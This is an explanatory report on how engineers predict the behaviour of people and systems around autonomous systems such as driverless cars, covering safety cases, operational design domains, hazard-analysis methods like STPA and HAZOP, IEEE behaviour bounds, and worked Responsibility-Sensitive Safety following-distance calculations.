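# Predicting the behaviour of people and systems around an AI system, and analysing its operation outside its design domain

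## What has to be predicted, and the basic terms

A driverless car, a delivery drone or an automatic insulin pump works among people and machines that its makers do not control. Whether it harms anyone depends partly on its design and partly on its surroundings, meaning what those people and machines do and the weather, road or patient it has to deal with. To show that such a system is safe, engineers therefore have to predict its surroundings too. They make assumptions about who will come near the system, how those people will act and where it will run, and they need a plan in case an assumption is false. Most of the methods for this work come from automated driving.

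A driverless car carries a passenger along a suburban road. The road has one lane each way, a speed limit of 50 km/h, a school, a few side streets and parked cars along the kerb. Pedestrians cross wherever it suits them, cyclists share the lane and other drivers back out of driveways. The makers designed the car for mapped streets like this one, in daylight or under street lighting, and in dry weather or moderate rain, but not for ice, snow or floodwater.

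To argue that the car is safe enough, its makers write a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, which centres on a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

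The words "in a stated environment" matter because the safety case depends on assumptions about that environment. For example, it may require the suburban car to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Hawkins and colleagues note that calculating this distance requires assumed values for how hard each vehicle can brake and how well the road grips. An assumed limit on another road user, such as its hardest braking, is called a behaviour bound. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed, or wet leaves reduce the road's grip, the gap will be too short even though the arithmetic is correct.

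Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, point out that a requirement is valid only in the context its writers assumed. They interviewed 13 people, most of them at car makers and suppliers, and heard that colleagues do not always make clear which of the things they pass on are assumptions. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common this problem is, but it is serious wherever it occurs because nobody can test an assumption that was not written down.

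### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the common vocabulary for safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pedestrian to trace the steps from hazard to harm. In public traffic, the possibility of hitting someone stays latent until the car does something dangerous, such as failing to slow down, while a pedestrian is close by. This is a hazardous event, and it leads to harm if nobody manages to control it. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the source of the danger arises, how long the car spends where it could hurt someone, and how likely someone or something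 is to avert the collision.

As an invented example, suppose the suburban car passes 100 pedestrians a day who are about to cross, overlooks one in 10,000 of them, and hits one in ten of those it overlooks, because the other nine jump back. It would then hit someone about once every 1,000 days. Only the one-in-10,000 rate describes the car alone. Predicting collisions also requires predicting how many people will cross that road and how quickly they will notice that a car is not slowing. If pedestrians come to trust driverless cars and stop watching them, the risk rises even though the car has not changed.

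Standards differ on what counts as a hazard, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) shows by comparing their definitions. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, a hazard comes from a malfunction. ISO 21448 adds dangerous behaviour that occurs without a malfunction, when the designers' specification has a gap or the sensors reach their limits. This wider definition is the relevant one for predicting a vehicle's surroundings, because a car with no faults can still hit a cyclist whose turn its designers never considered.

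Both standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so some risk remains in a system that engineers call safe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The comparison covers only the conditions the makers designed the vehicle for.

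### Scenarios

A scene describes the road, the weather, and everyone's position at one moment. A scenario describes how a first scene develops over time through a series of actions and events. For example, the suburban car nearing a junction while a cyclist approaches from the right is a scene, and what the two of them do over the next five seconds is a scenario.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario with a fixed formula that states what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision it takes. For example, a car is waiting to turn out of a side street, a cyclist is coming from the right, and the car pulls out. To find such scenarios, analysts go through each decision the system has to make. They list what might really be there, what the software might detect, and each available option, then work out the result of every combination.

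The exercise reveals dangers that a search for collisions alone might miss. Suppose the software registers a cyclist who isn't there and the car stops. Hawkins and colleagues count this needless stop as potentially hazardous because a vehicle behind may run into the car. Recognising the hazard depends on predicting that the driver behind, who sees an empty road, will not expect the car to brake. The formula leaves out the software's error because that error is only one possible cause, and a fault in the brakes could produce the same hazardous scenario.

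### The operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work safely. The term comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering association SAE International; ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. These conditions can restrict the environment, place and time of day, or require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent, and the definition allows other restrictions. Each feature can have its own ODD, so one car may have several, such as a wide one for motorway driving and a narrow one for automated parking.

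Some limits come from perception and others from the vehicle's physical abilities. *Defining the operating environment*, by Hawkins and colleagues, gives the examples of low, bright sun, which can impair cameras, and water or ice, which lengthens stopping distances. How finely to describe the conditions is a matter of judgement. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues advise listing children and adults separately, since a single entry for "people" would hide differences that affect safety. But every added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and at some point the analysis becomes unmanageable.

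The choice of ODD also determines much of what analysts must predict. ASAM, a standards association, contrasts a low-speed shuttle on fixed urban routes, which meets pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system limited to dry, divided four-lane roads. The shuttle poses the harder prediction problem, even though it drives more slowly.

Hawkins and colleagues give examples of ODDs for other systems. A drone's ODD might be limited to steady winds below 15 km/h and gusts of up to 20 km/h. A self-navigating ship's ODD might require a minimum margin of channel width. For software that detects tumours in medical images, the ODD might be a range of patient ages, with a gap if the training data covered only patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85.

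A minimal risk condition is a stable state, such as a safe stop, that a system reaches when it cannot or should not continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists reasons for needing one, including departure from the ODD, breakdowns and a human driver ignoring a request to take over. In January 2020 the entry described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but by June it required only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

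The weaker wording is more realistic. Draft text for the UN rules, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, lists stopping in the traffic lane as one possible end state, along with stopping on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. A car stopped in a lane gets in other people's way. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference from robotaxis, and note that such interference often involves a vehicle that has immobilised itself to avoid a crash. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but they took up time and attention that crews needed for emergencies.

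### Possible and reasonably foreseeable behaviour

No designer can plan for everything that other people could physically do, because a car that had to rule out every possible collision could not drive at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pedestrian stands on the pavement one metre from the suburban car's path. That person could leap out at three metres per second and be in front of the car a third of a second later. At 30 km/h, braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 1.2 seconds to stop. If detection and brake response take 0.3 seconds, almost no time is left for braking, and the car could stop in time only if it had been moving at less than 1 km/h. A busy pavement has a pedestrian like this every few metres. Even crawling would not rule out a collision, because an oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line and hit the car while it was standing still.

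Designers therefore plan for reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which is behaviour likely enough that they can be expected to allow for it. Whether a movement is reasonably foreseeable can depend on where it happens. Beside a school, a child running out between parked cars is reasonably foreseeable, so the car should slow down there. An adult at a bus stop suddenly jumping into the road is possible, but not likely enough to count as reasonably foreseeable.

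Nolte and colleagues openly acknowledge that this restriction leaves some risk. Developers cannot foresee every scenario on open roads, and extreme caution would sacrifice the mobility that the car is meant to provide, so they can reduce risk to a tolerable level but never remove it. Nolte and colleagues find the same concession in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, whose phrase "reasonable foreseeable and preventable" implies that some collisions will remain. Koopman and Widen are more worried about the hazards that the restriction excludes. If a large share of the danger comes from many very rare hazards, leaving out everything improbable could leave out much of the total risk.

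EU Regulation 2022/1426 describes nominal traffic scenarios as reasonably foreseeable situations inside the ODD, but it also requires manufacturers to select critical scenarios, which include unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. A designer may decide that the car need not avoid every collision in such a case, but the car should still brake.

### Four kinds of behaviour

An analysis has to cover ordinary behaviour, mistakes, misuse and hostile behaviour. On the suburban road, a cyclist who swings out around a parked car is behaving ordinarily. So are the many drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, because ordinary behaviour is what people commonly do, even if the traffic code forbids it. A driver who misjudges a gap and pulls out too late is making a mistake.

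Misuse means using the system in a way its maker did not intend, without the aim of causing harm. A passenger who keeps a foot in the door to make the car wait is misusing it. Koopman and Widen give the example of someone who switches on a motorway-only system on a road with cross traffic. Hostile behaviour is intended to obstruct, damage or mislead the system, or to cause harm through it. Examples include standing in front of the car to trap the passenger and dazzling its cameras with a laser.

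A pedestrian in the road could fall under several of these headings, and the cases may look the same to the car's cameras. The distinction matters because the evidence differs between them. Traffic records can show roughly how often people cross mid-block or misjudge a gap in traffic, but they are a poor guide to the behaviour of an attacker, who picks the moment when the system is weakest and can repeat whatever worked.

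Engineering practice imperfectly reflects this division. The European definition of operational safety covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and errors by occupants and other road users. Nolte and colleagues list malicious security attacks as a separate source of hazards with its own standard, ISO 21434, for vehicle cybersecurity. A hostile pedestrian who blocks the car isn't attacking a computer, so both analyses could miss this case unless somebody takes responsibility for it.

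### Excursions and surprises

An excursion is a period in which the system keeps operating autonomously outside its ODD, for any reason. An excursion begins if a burst drain floods the suburban road and the car drives on into the water, but not if a human driver takes over at the water's edge, because the system is then no longer driving. A false alarm is not an excursion either. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on automated valet parking, allows a car that only appears to have left its ODD, because of a brief error in locating itself, to carry on once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

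A surprise inside the operational design domain (ODD) is a different kind of failure. Hawkins and colleagues note that an open environment such as an urban street has too many possible scenarios to list them all. Some scenarios within the stated conditions will be missing from the analysis, so nobody will have prepared for them. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus but ignored the rear half, and the car drove into the back. If the ODD allowed buses and the weather was fine, the car was within its stated conditions when it crashed.

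The two failures call for different defences. To handle excursions, a system can carry an ODD monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is still within its domain, and can move to a minimal risk condition if it is not. The monitor would not have helped with the bus, because it would have correctly reported that the system was within its domain. Defending against that kind of failure requires a more thorough search for scenarios beforehand and a design that copes tolerably with events nobody listed.

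Whether an event counts as an excursion or a surprise depends on how the makers wrote the ODD. Koopman and Widen imagine a perception system that was trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing and fails to recognise a construction worker dressed in yellow. This is an excursion if the ODD excludes roadworks, and a surprise if the ODD says nothing about roadworks or clothing. The worker is in equal danger in both cases. Partly for this reason, Koopman and Widen would remove the phrase "given environment" from the definition of a safety case. They argue that a human driver used to keep the vehicle within its limits, and that without the driver, the system must enforce those limits itself and respond acceptably when events push it past them. Hawkins and colleagues keep the phrase but split the top-level claim into two, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined context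 and that it remains so outside it. Both approaches require the makers of the suburban car to explain what it will do in the flood.

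## Finding the people and systems that will interact with it

The makers of the suburban car can prepare for a flood, a cyclist or a reversing van only if somebody has thought of it. Their analyst lists the interacting entities, meaning every person, animal, vehicle, device or software agent whose behaviour can affect the car's safety or be affected by it, and then works out how each one could make one of the car's decisions dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues divide this work into steps in the first two stages of their eight-stage method.

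### Describing the surroundings

The analyst starts by identifying what the system does on its own. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a robot that carries parcels around an office but relies on a person to load and unload them. Whoever does this goes on the list of people and systems that interact with the robot, because they will regularly reach into it.

The next task is to describe the ODD in enough detail. For the office robot, an entry for "walls" is too coarse, because some sensors, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser light), can miss glass walls. The description has to state what the walls and doors are made of, just as the shuttle bus's description has to distinguish children from adults.

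Nobody can know at the outset which details will matter, and Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, advise against trying to record them all. A team that catalogues the clothing of every passer-by and the colour of every cabinet may end up building software to recognise things that don't affect safety. Osborne and Hawkins would start with rough entries, such as "moisture", and add detail after each round of design and safety analysis. Once the team has chosen a camera and tyres, it can ask whether rain will blur the lens or a spillage will make the wheels slip. But a rough entry can hide a danger until someone asks the right question. If the entry says only "wall" and the team picks lidar, an analyst must still think to ask whether any of the walls are glass, which lidar can fail to detect.

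### Entities with no part in the task

A description built around the system's job tends to leave out people and things unrelated to that job. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives the example of a robot waiter. Its designers plan for customers and tables, but a café may also contain pets, guide dogs, holes in the floor and children who are not ordering anything. Conventional machines rarely have to handle such encounters alone, because a human operator deals with them or the site prevents them.

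*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory analysed a robot waiter in 2011. Over six sessions, the team applied a fixed set of prompts about what could go wrong to tasks such as picking up a drink. They identified a comprehensive range of internal errors, such as an arm failing to move, but the only things outside the robot that they identified were those already in the task description. The team needed to know what the robot might hit to judge how serious a fault was, because knocking over a child is far more serious than knocking over a chair.

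Dogramadzi and colleagues responded with a new set of prompts for the surroundings. These cover background features such as floor surfaces and temperature, objects that do not act with a purpose, and agents, which include automatic machines, autonomous systems, animals and people. On the suburban road, "animals" might lead an analyst to think of a loose dog, and "autonomous systems" of a delivery robot waiting at the kerb. In a first trial, four people identified numerous safety requirements for the robot waiter in less than two hours. They needed the researchers' guidance to finish and ignored one column of the worksheet, so the trial does not show how well the prompts work without that help.

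### From steps to decisions

The analyst must now connect these entities to what the system does. Suppose the suburban car approaches a roundabout in a country that drives on the left, where it must give way to traffic from its right. Following Hawkins and colleagues, the analyst decides where the scenario begins and ends and divides it into steps. At some steps the car needs information, which the analyst writes as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cyclist is on the roundabout to the right. At other steps the car has to make a choice, such as whether to enter or stop and wait.

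Hawkins and colleagues distinguish understanding from deciding. For an automatic insulin pump, classifying a patient's blood sugar as high is understanding, and choosing whether to change the dose is deciding. Leaving the dose alone is also a decision, and it can harm the patient by delaying treatment.

At the roundabout, a cyclist is either there or not, the software either registers a cyclist or doesn't, and the car takes one of two options, which makes eight combinations. Hawkins and colleagues discuss some of them, and the rest can be worked out in the same way.

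| Cyclist really there? | Cyclist registered? | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Enter | Hazardous: the car may hit the cyclist |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Safe: the driver behind can see the reason for the stop |
| Yes | No | Enter | Hazardous: the car may hit the cyclist |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Safe by luck: the car had no reason to wait |
| No | Yes | Enter | No harm this time, but the same choice could hit a real cyclist |
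| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Hazardous: the driver behind may run into the car |
| No | No | Enter | Safe |
| No | No | Stop and wait | Hazardous: the driver behind may run into the car |

The four hazardous rows reduce to two hazardous scenarios, because the formula for a hazardous scenario leaves out what the software registered. In one, the car approaches the roundabout with a cyclist to its right and enters. In the other, it approaches an empty roundabout and stops. The separate rows still help engineers fix the problem, because a car that registers the cyclist and enters anyway needs better decision rules, while a car that never registered the cyclist needs better perception.

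The analyst can also estimate how bad each outcome would be. Hawkins and colleagues note that hitting a cyclist may be fatal, while hitting another car may cause only minor injuries. Ice can make a collision with another car worse, because the struck car may slide into a fixed object.

The table records only whether the cyclist is there, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to predict behaviour. The car could register the cyclist correctly, wrongly predict that they will turn off before reaching its entry, and pull out as they carry on round. To catch this case, the analyst has to add the cyclist's next move as another condition. Each added yes-or-no condition multiplies the number of rows by four, since it has two real values and two registered ones. Three conditions give 128 rows and ten give more than two million, so the analyst has to choose which conditions to include.

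### What others might do next

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, gives guidance on that choice in SCSC-153B, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. Three of its groups of objectives cover the world around the system, and they differ in how much control the developer has.

The developer has most control over the things the system is meant to connect to, such as maintenance equipment and outside sources of data, which the club calls interacting items. The developer should identify the items that affect safety and check that the system stays safe both when they work as intended and when they fail or supply wrong information. For instance, a maintenance tool might put the suburban car into a special mode that nobody switches off before the car returns to the road.

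The objectives for people are reasonable demands, suitable interfaces, training for users and maintainers, and protection against hostile acts. To help with the last of these, the club suggests red teaming, in which people play the attacker. The environment covers everything the developer has little influence over, including the weather and most other road users. The developer should identify which parts of it matter to safety, and the running system should track which entities are present, what they are likely to do and the worst they could do.

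On the roundabout, the cyclist will probably keep circling at a steady speed, but in the worst case might brake hard or fall off in front of the car. A car that planned only for the likely action would have no room left if the cyclist fell, but planning for everything physically possible would again leave it unable to move. The objective does not specify how bad a worst case the designer must allow for.

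The club acknowledged in 2022 that its objectives were based more on theory than on practice, although several projects had used them. It has since published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

Other people's behaviour also depends on what the system does. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (2021) warns that unusual behaviour by an autonomous system, even if harmless in itself, may provoke a person or another machine into doing something dangerous. Suppose the suburban car stops at the empty roundabout and stays there. The driver behind loses patience, pulls out around it and hits a pedestrian who was hidden by the stationary car. The decision table lists only a rear-end collision for this stop. To find the other accident, the analyst has to continue the scenario past the car's decision and ask what everyone nearby would do next.

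A fleet can cause a similar problem. The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that systems that keep learning in service may look identical but behave differently, which could confuse the people around them. A pedestrian who has learned that one self-driving car always gives way may step out in front of an identical-looking one that doesn't.

### Guide words, control diagrams and triggering conditions

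A decision table treats "stop" as a single option, but a car can stop late, too hard or for too long. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts look for these variations by applying guide words such as "no", "more", "early" and "late" to each intended action. For giving way at the roundabout, "late" could mean that the car brakes only at the line, and the cyclist swerves to avoid a collision that would not have happened. The Safety Critical Systems Club advises applying the words to the whole vehicle, as in "the vehicle stops too late", as well as to components such as the brakes. The University of York adds that autonomous systems may need extra guide words.

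Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system, showing the commands sent and the feedback returned. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for causes, and *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) notes that this search covers more than faults.

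The diagram can reveal people and systems that are nowhere near the road. Suppose a remote operator can tell the suburban car to proceed when the car is unsure. If the video arrives two seconds late, the operator may see an empty roundabout and send the car into the path of a cyclist. This can happen even when the operator, the software and the video link are all working within their specifications. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives this kind of danger as a reason for using STPA, which may be better than older methods at spotting hazardous interactions between components.

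Guide words and a control diagram may not explain why the software overlooked the cyclist. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) approaches this through triggering conditions, which are specific conditions in a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction by the system. Its example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's poor recognition is the functional insufficiency. Harm requires both, as well as someone in a position to be hurt.

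At the roundabout, the triggering condition could be low sun behind the cyclist, and the insufficiency could be the camera's poor handling of glare. The analyst can then ask how often the sun is at that angle when cyclists are present, and engineers can test the camera in those conditions. ISO also treats some misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a town, as a potential triggering condition.

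### Comparing what the methods find

Few studies have compared these methods directly. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, screened more than 600 papers and kept only 20. They then held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground mining and remotely operated coal plants. Each group tried four methods:

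- HAZID, a broad search for unwanted events;
- FMECA, which works through the ways each component can fail;
- STPA;
- SAfER, which considers the strategies people might use, such as guessing, copying others or following the written procedure.

No method was effective alone across all three cases. Participants found HAZID the most useful for identifying threats, while SAfER had the highest overall effectiveness. However, each method had only about 75 minutes, including the introduction, and HAZID always came first and STPA last. Participants therefore had little time to learn STPA and reached it at the end of a long day.

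Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from a component's failure. STPA produced a wider variety of software safety requirements, but analysts with little or no experience needed more time to carry it out.

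Kaloudi and Li reached a similar view in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, which examines how four methods would handle a drone swarm fed false data. A version of STPA could represent interactions among components, while a failure-mode method dealt with components one at a time. Neither could handle uncertainty. The comparison was qualitative, so it cannot show how many more hazards an STPA team would find in practice.

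*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) lists 24 accidents to prevent, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated vehicle at the car supplier Continental. The analysis was large, but these counts don't measure what share of the real dangers it found. A team could double its hazard count by splitting every hazard in two. According to the University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, results also depend on the scope of the study, its level of detail and the lead analyst's experience, so two teams using the same method may produce different lists.

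### Whether a list can be complete

No method can prove that its list includes every hazard in an open environment. Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that numerical risk estimates assume the set of contributing hazards is complete, so if one is missing, the developer may build a system that is less reliable than it needs to be. Dogramadzi and colleagues add that a tidy set of guide words can look exhaustive and mislead a manufacturer into thinking its analysis is exhaustive too.

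Harper and Caleb-Solly aim for complete coverage of categories instead of individual cases. An analyst cannot list every animal that might enter a café but can show that they considered animals. This suits the British legal duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", under which a developer needs to show that they searched systematically for foreseeable harm. Harper and Caleb-Solly concede that they have no formal proof that their original categories cover everything, and that the remaining risk might still be unacceptable after every practicable precaution. The categories also help little if an analyst ticks off "people" after considering only adults on foot.

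Records from systems in service can expose scenarios missing from the list, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the list against them. But a record with no unlisted scenarios doesn't prove that the list is complete. Suppose the suburban car enters roundabouts 10,000 times without meeting an unlisted scenario. If those entries were independent and typical, the true rate of unlisted scenarios could still be as high as about one in 3,300 entries, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet making 100,000 entries a day would meet about 30 unlisted scenarios daily. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that a large fleet may produce too much data for anyone to analyse all of it, so the developer has to justify which records to examine. If the car stores only what its software detected, the records will also omit whatever the software missed.

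Developers can also measure situation coverage, which is how many of the situations on the list their tests have included. This can reveal, for instance, that no test has included a cyclist at a wet roundabout at night. But tests can cover the whole list and still miss situations that aren't on it. Simulation allows many more tests, but Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that if a rare event never appears in a simulator, the cause may be a flaw in the simulator. Under ISO 21448, developers evaluate the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios separately from the risk from known ones.

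Some scenarios will stay unlisted, so Hawkins and colleagues also want systems to be resilient, meaning able to adapt safely to events nobody planned for. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests, for example, that a vehicle could travel more slowly when its readings of its surroundings are uncertain. The suburban car could then slow down for an unfamiliar shape in the road without recognising it as a mattress. This works only if the software detects the uncertainty, because the car won't slow down if the software wrongly classifies the road as empty.

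## Setting limits on what others are assumed to do

Once the analyst has listed the driver ahead, the cyclist and the child on the pavement, the designers have to set limits on what they assume each might do. If they underestimate how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, the suburban car will follow too closely, and if they overestimate it, the car will hang back so far that it slows the traffic and annoys the drivers behind.

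### Which behaviour needs a limit

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), covers how to choose behaviour bounds. Its working group took a set of common driving situations and identified which features of each kind of road user's movement matter to safety. For each feature, developers must consider a limit on what is reasonably foreseeable, which IEEE defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

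An overview from January 2022, shortly before publication, describes seven situations. Five of them show how the limits vary:

| Situation | Limits to assume for the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving with someone behind | Highest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
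| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing ahead | Highest speed, quickest change of heading, longest response time |
| A junction with hidden road users | Hardest braking, highest forward and sideways acceleration, quickest change of heading |

Which extreme of behaviour is dangerous depends on where the other person is. For example, a driver ahead is dangerous if they brake hard, and a driver behind if they brake weakly.

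The standard names these quantities but leaves the values to the developer, because no single value would suit every road. IEEE's working group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. In one laboratory study, people walked at up to 1.8 m/s and jogged at up to 4 m/s. Among people crossing illegally at junctions, the highest recorded speed was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in another, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car designed for everyone to move at 12.4 m/s could hardly drive past a pavement, while one designed for 1.8 m/s would be unprepared for a running child. Choosing a limit from such data is a separate problem, as is deciding how rare a behaviour must be before designers may ignore it.

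By 2022, regulators had set few limits on what an automated vehicle may assume others will do. German rules allowed a system to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping classed braking by the system itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE treated this figure as a line between foreseeable and unforeseeable behaviour, although it applies only to the automated car's own braking. IEEE knew of no other such assumptions in regulation.

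IEEE (2025) later gave guidance on choosing values in IEEE 3321-2024, published on 28 April 2025. The guidance covers how to find suitable values for a scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and check them by examining how the car's safety model behaves when it uses them. For example, a developer might assume a low top speed for a pedestrian standing at the kerb and raise it once that person starts to run.

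An amendment, 2846a, extends the original list. The plans that appear alongside IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* include merging lanes, lane changes, more kinds of road user and guidance on building complex scenarios from simple ones. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. IEEE's catalogue lists the amendment as an approved draft, but the entry is undated, so the formal version may have come out since.

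### Calculating a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model that turns such limits into distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They based it on the legal duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable care but don't have to plan for the most extreme things other people could do. RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

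- do not hit anyone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- treat right of way as something others give, not something to take;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

To see how the first rule becomes a distance, suppose two cars are driving in the same lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking the designers assume. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond and, in the worst case, spends that time accelerating at 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², the least it commits to. A car that slows steadily from speed v at rate b takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it travels v²/2b. The rest of the calculation is addition and subtraction:

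| Part of the calculation | Formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's travel at its original speed before it responds | vρ | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel because it was accelerating | ½aρ² | 0.25 m |
| Follower's braking distance, now from 21 m/s | (v + aρ)²/2b | 55.1 m |
| Lead car's braking distance, subtracted | u²/2B | 25.0 m |
| Safe gap | vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B | 40.4 m |

Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the lead car, ρ is the response time, a and b are the follower's acceleration and braking, and B is the assumed limit on the lead car's braking. If the total is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero. At this speed a car covers 40.4 metres in two seconds, so the result happens to match the "two-second rule" that many drivers learn.

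The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough as long as the follower brakes more weakly than the lead car, which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, identifies as a crucial assumption of the proof. Under this assumption, once the follower is faster, it stays faster until both cars have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest at the end.

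While the gap is larger than the safe distance, the car may drive without restriction. When the gap becomes too small, the car has to brake after its response time. Hasuo stresses that this rule is practical because the car can check it from present positions and speeds, without predicting the future. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to use the rule, in which a checker monitors the gap and switches control from the complex driving software to a simple braking controller when the gap is too short. The checker switches control back when the gap is well above the safe distance.

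*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars following RSS avoid collisions along the lane. The proof covers a mathematical model of two cars, so it applies to a real road only if the cars there stay within the assumed limits.

### Choosing the braking limit

Suppose the designers assume that the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s². Its assumed braking distance rises to 33.3 metres, and the safe gap falls from 40.4 to 32.0 metres. Traffic flows better, but if the lead car actually brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 8.3 metres earlier than the follower allowed for. A follower braking at 4 m/s² hits it at 8.2 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

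The follower could avoid this collision by braking at about 4.7 m/s². Most cars can do that on a dry road, so breaking a limit doesn't always cause a crash. On wet leaves, the follower might have no extra braking capacity.

Raising the limit on how hard the lead car is assumed to brake makes the following car more cautious. The German figure of 10 m/s² gives a gap of 45.4 metres. With no limit, the follower has to treat the lead car as if it were already standing still, and the gap grows to 65.4 metres, or 3.3 seconds. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes the same point with a racing car. If the follower had to guarantee that it would never hit anyone from behind, it would have to stay as far behind every family car as it would behind the car with the best brakes on any road.

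Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set reasonable values, because the values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may expect of others. They also suggest different values for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. So far, companies have done much of this work. IEEE's working group had eight voting members in May 2026, all of them companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, while regulators occasionally attended as observers. The companies know a lot about traffic, but they also benefit from values that let their cars drive faster, which is a good reason for someone else to check the values.

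### A child behind a parked van

The suburban car also needs limits on what it assumes about people it can't see. Under RSS, a car approaching a parked van has to assume that someone could be in any hidden spot, moving at any reasonable speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that without a limit on speed, nobody could ever pull out at a junction where a building blocks the view, because a fast enough car could always be approaching out of sight.

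The chosen limit strongly affects how fast the suburban car may drive. In an invented example, a child steps out from behind the van, 1.5 metres from the car's path. The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 m/s², and its designers want it to stop before the child reaches its path. If they assume 1.8 m/s, the highest walking speed in the laboratory study, the child needs 0.83 seconds and the car can pass the van at 13 km/h. If they assume the jogging speed of 4 m/s, the child needs less than 0.4 seconds and the car has to slow to about 2 km/h. If the car steers further out, so that its path is 3 metres from the van, the two speeds rise to 34 and 11 km/h.

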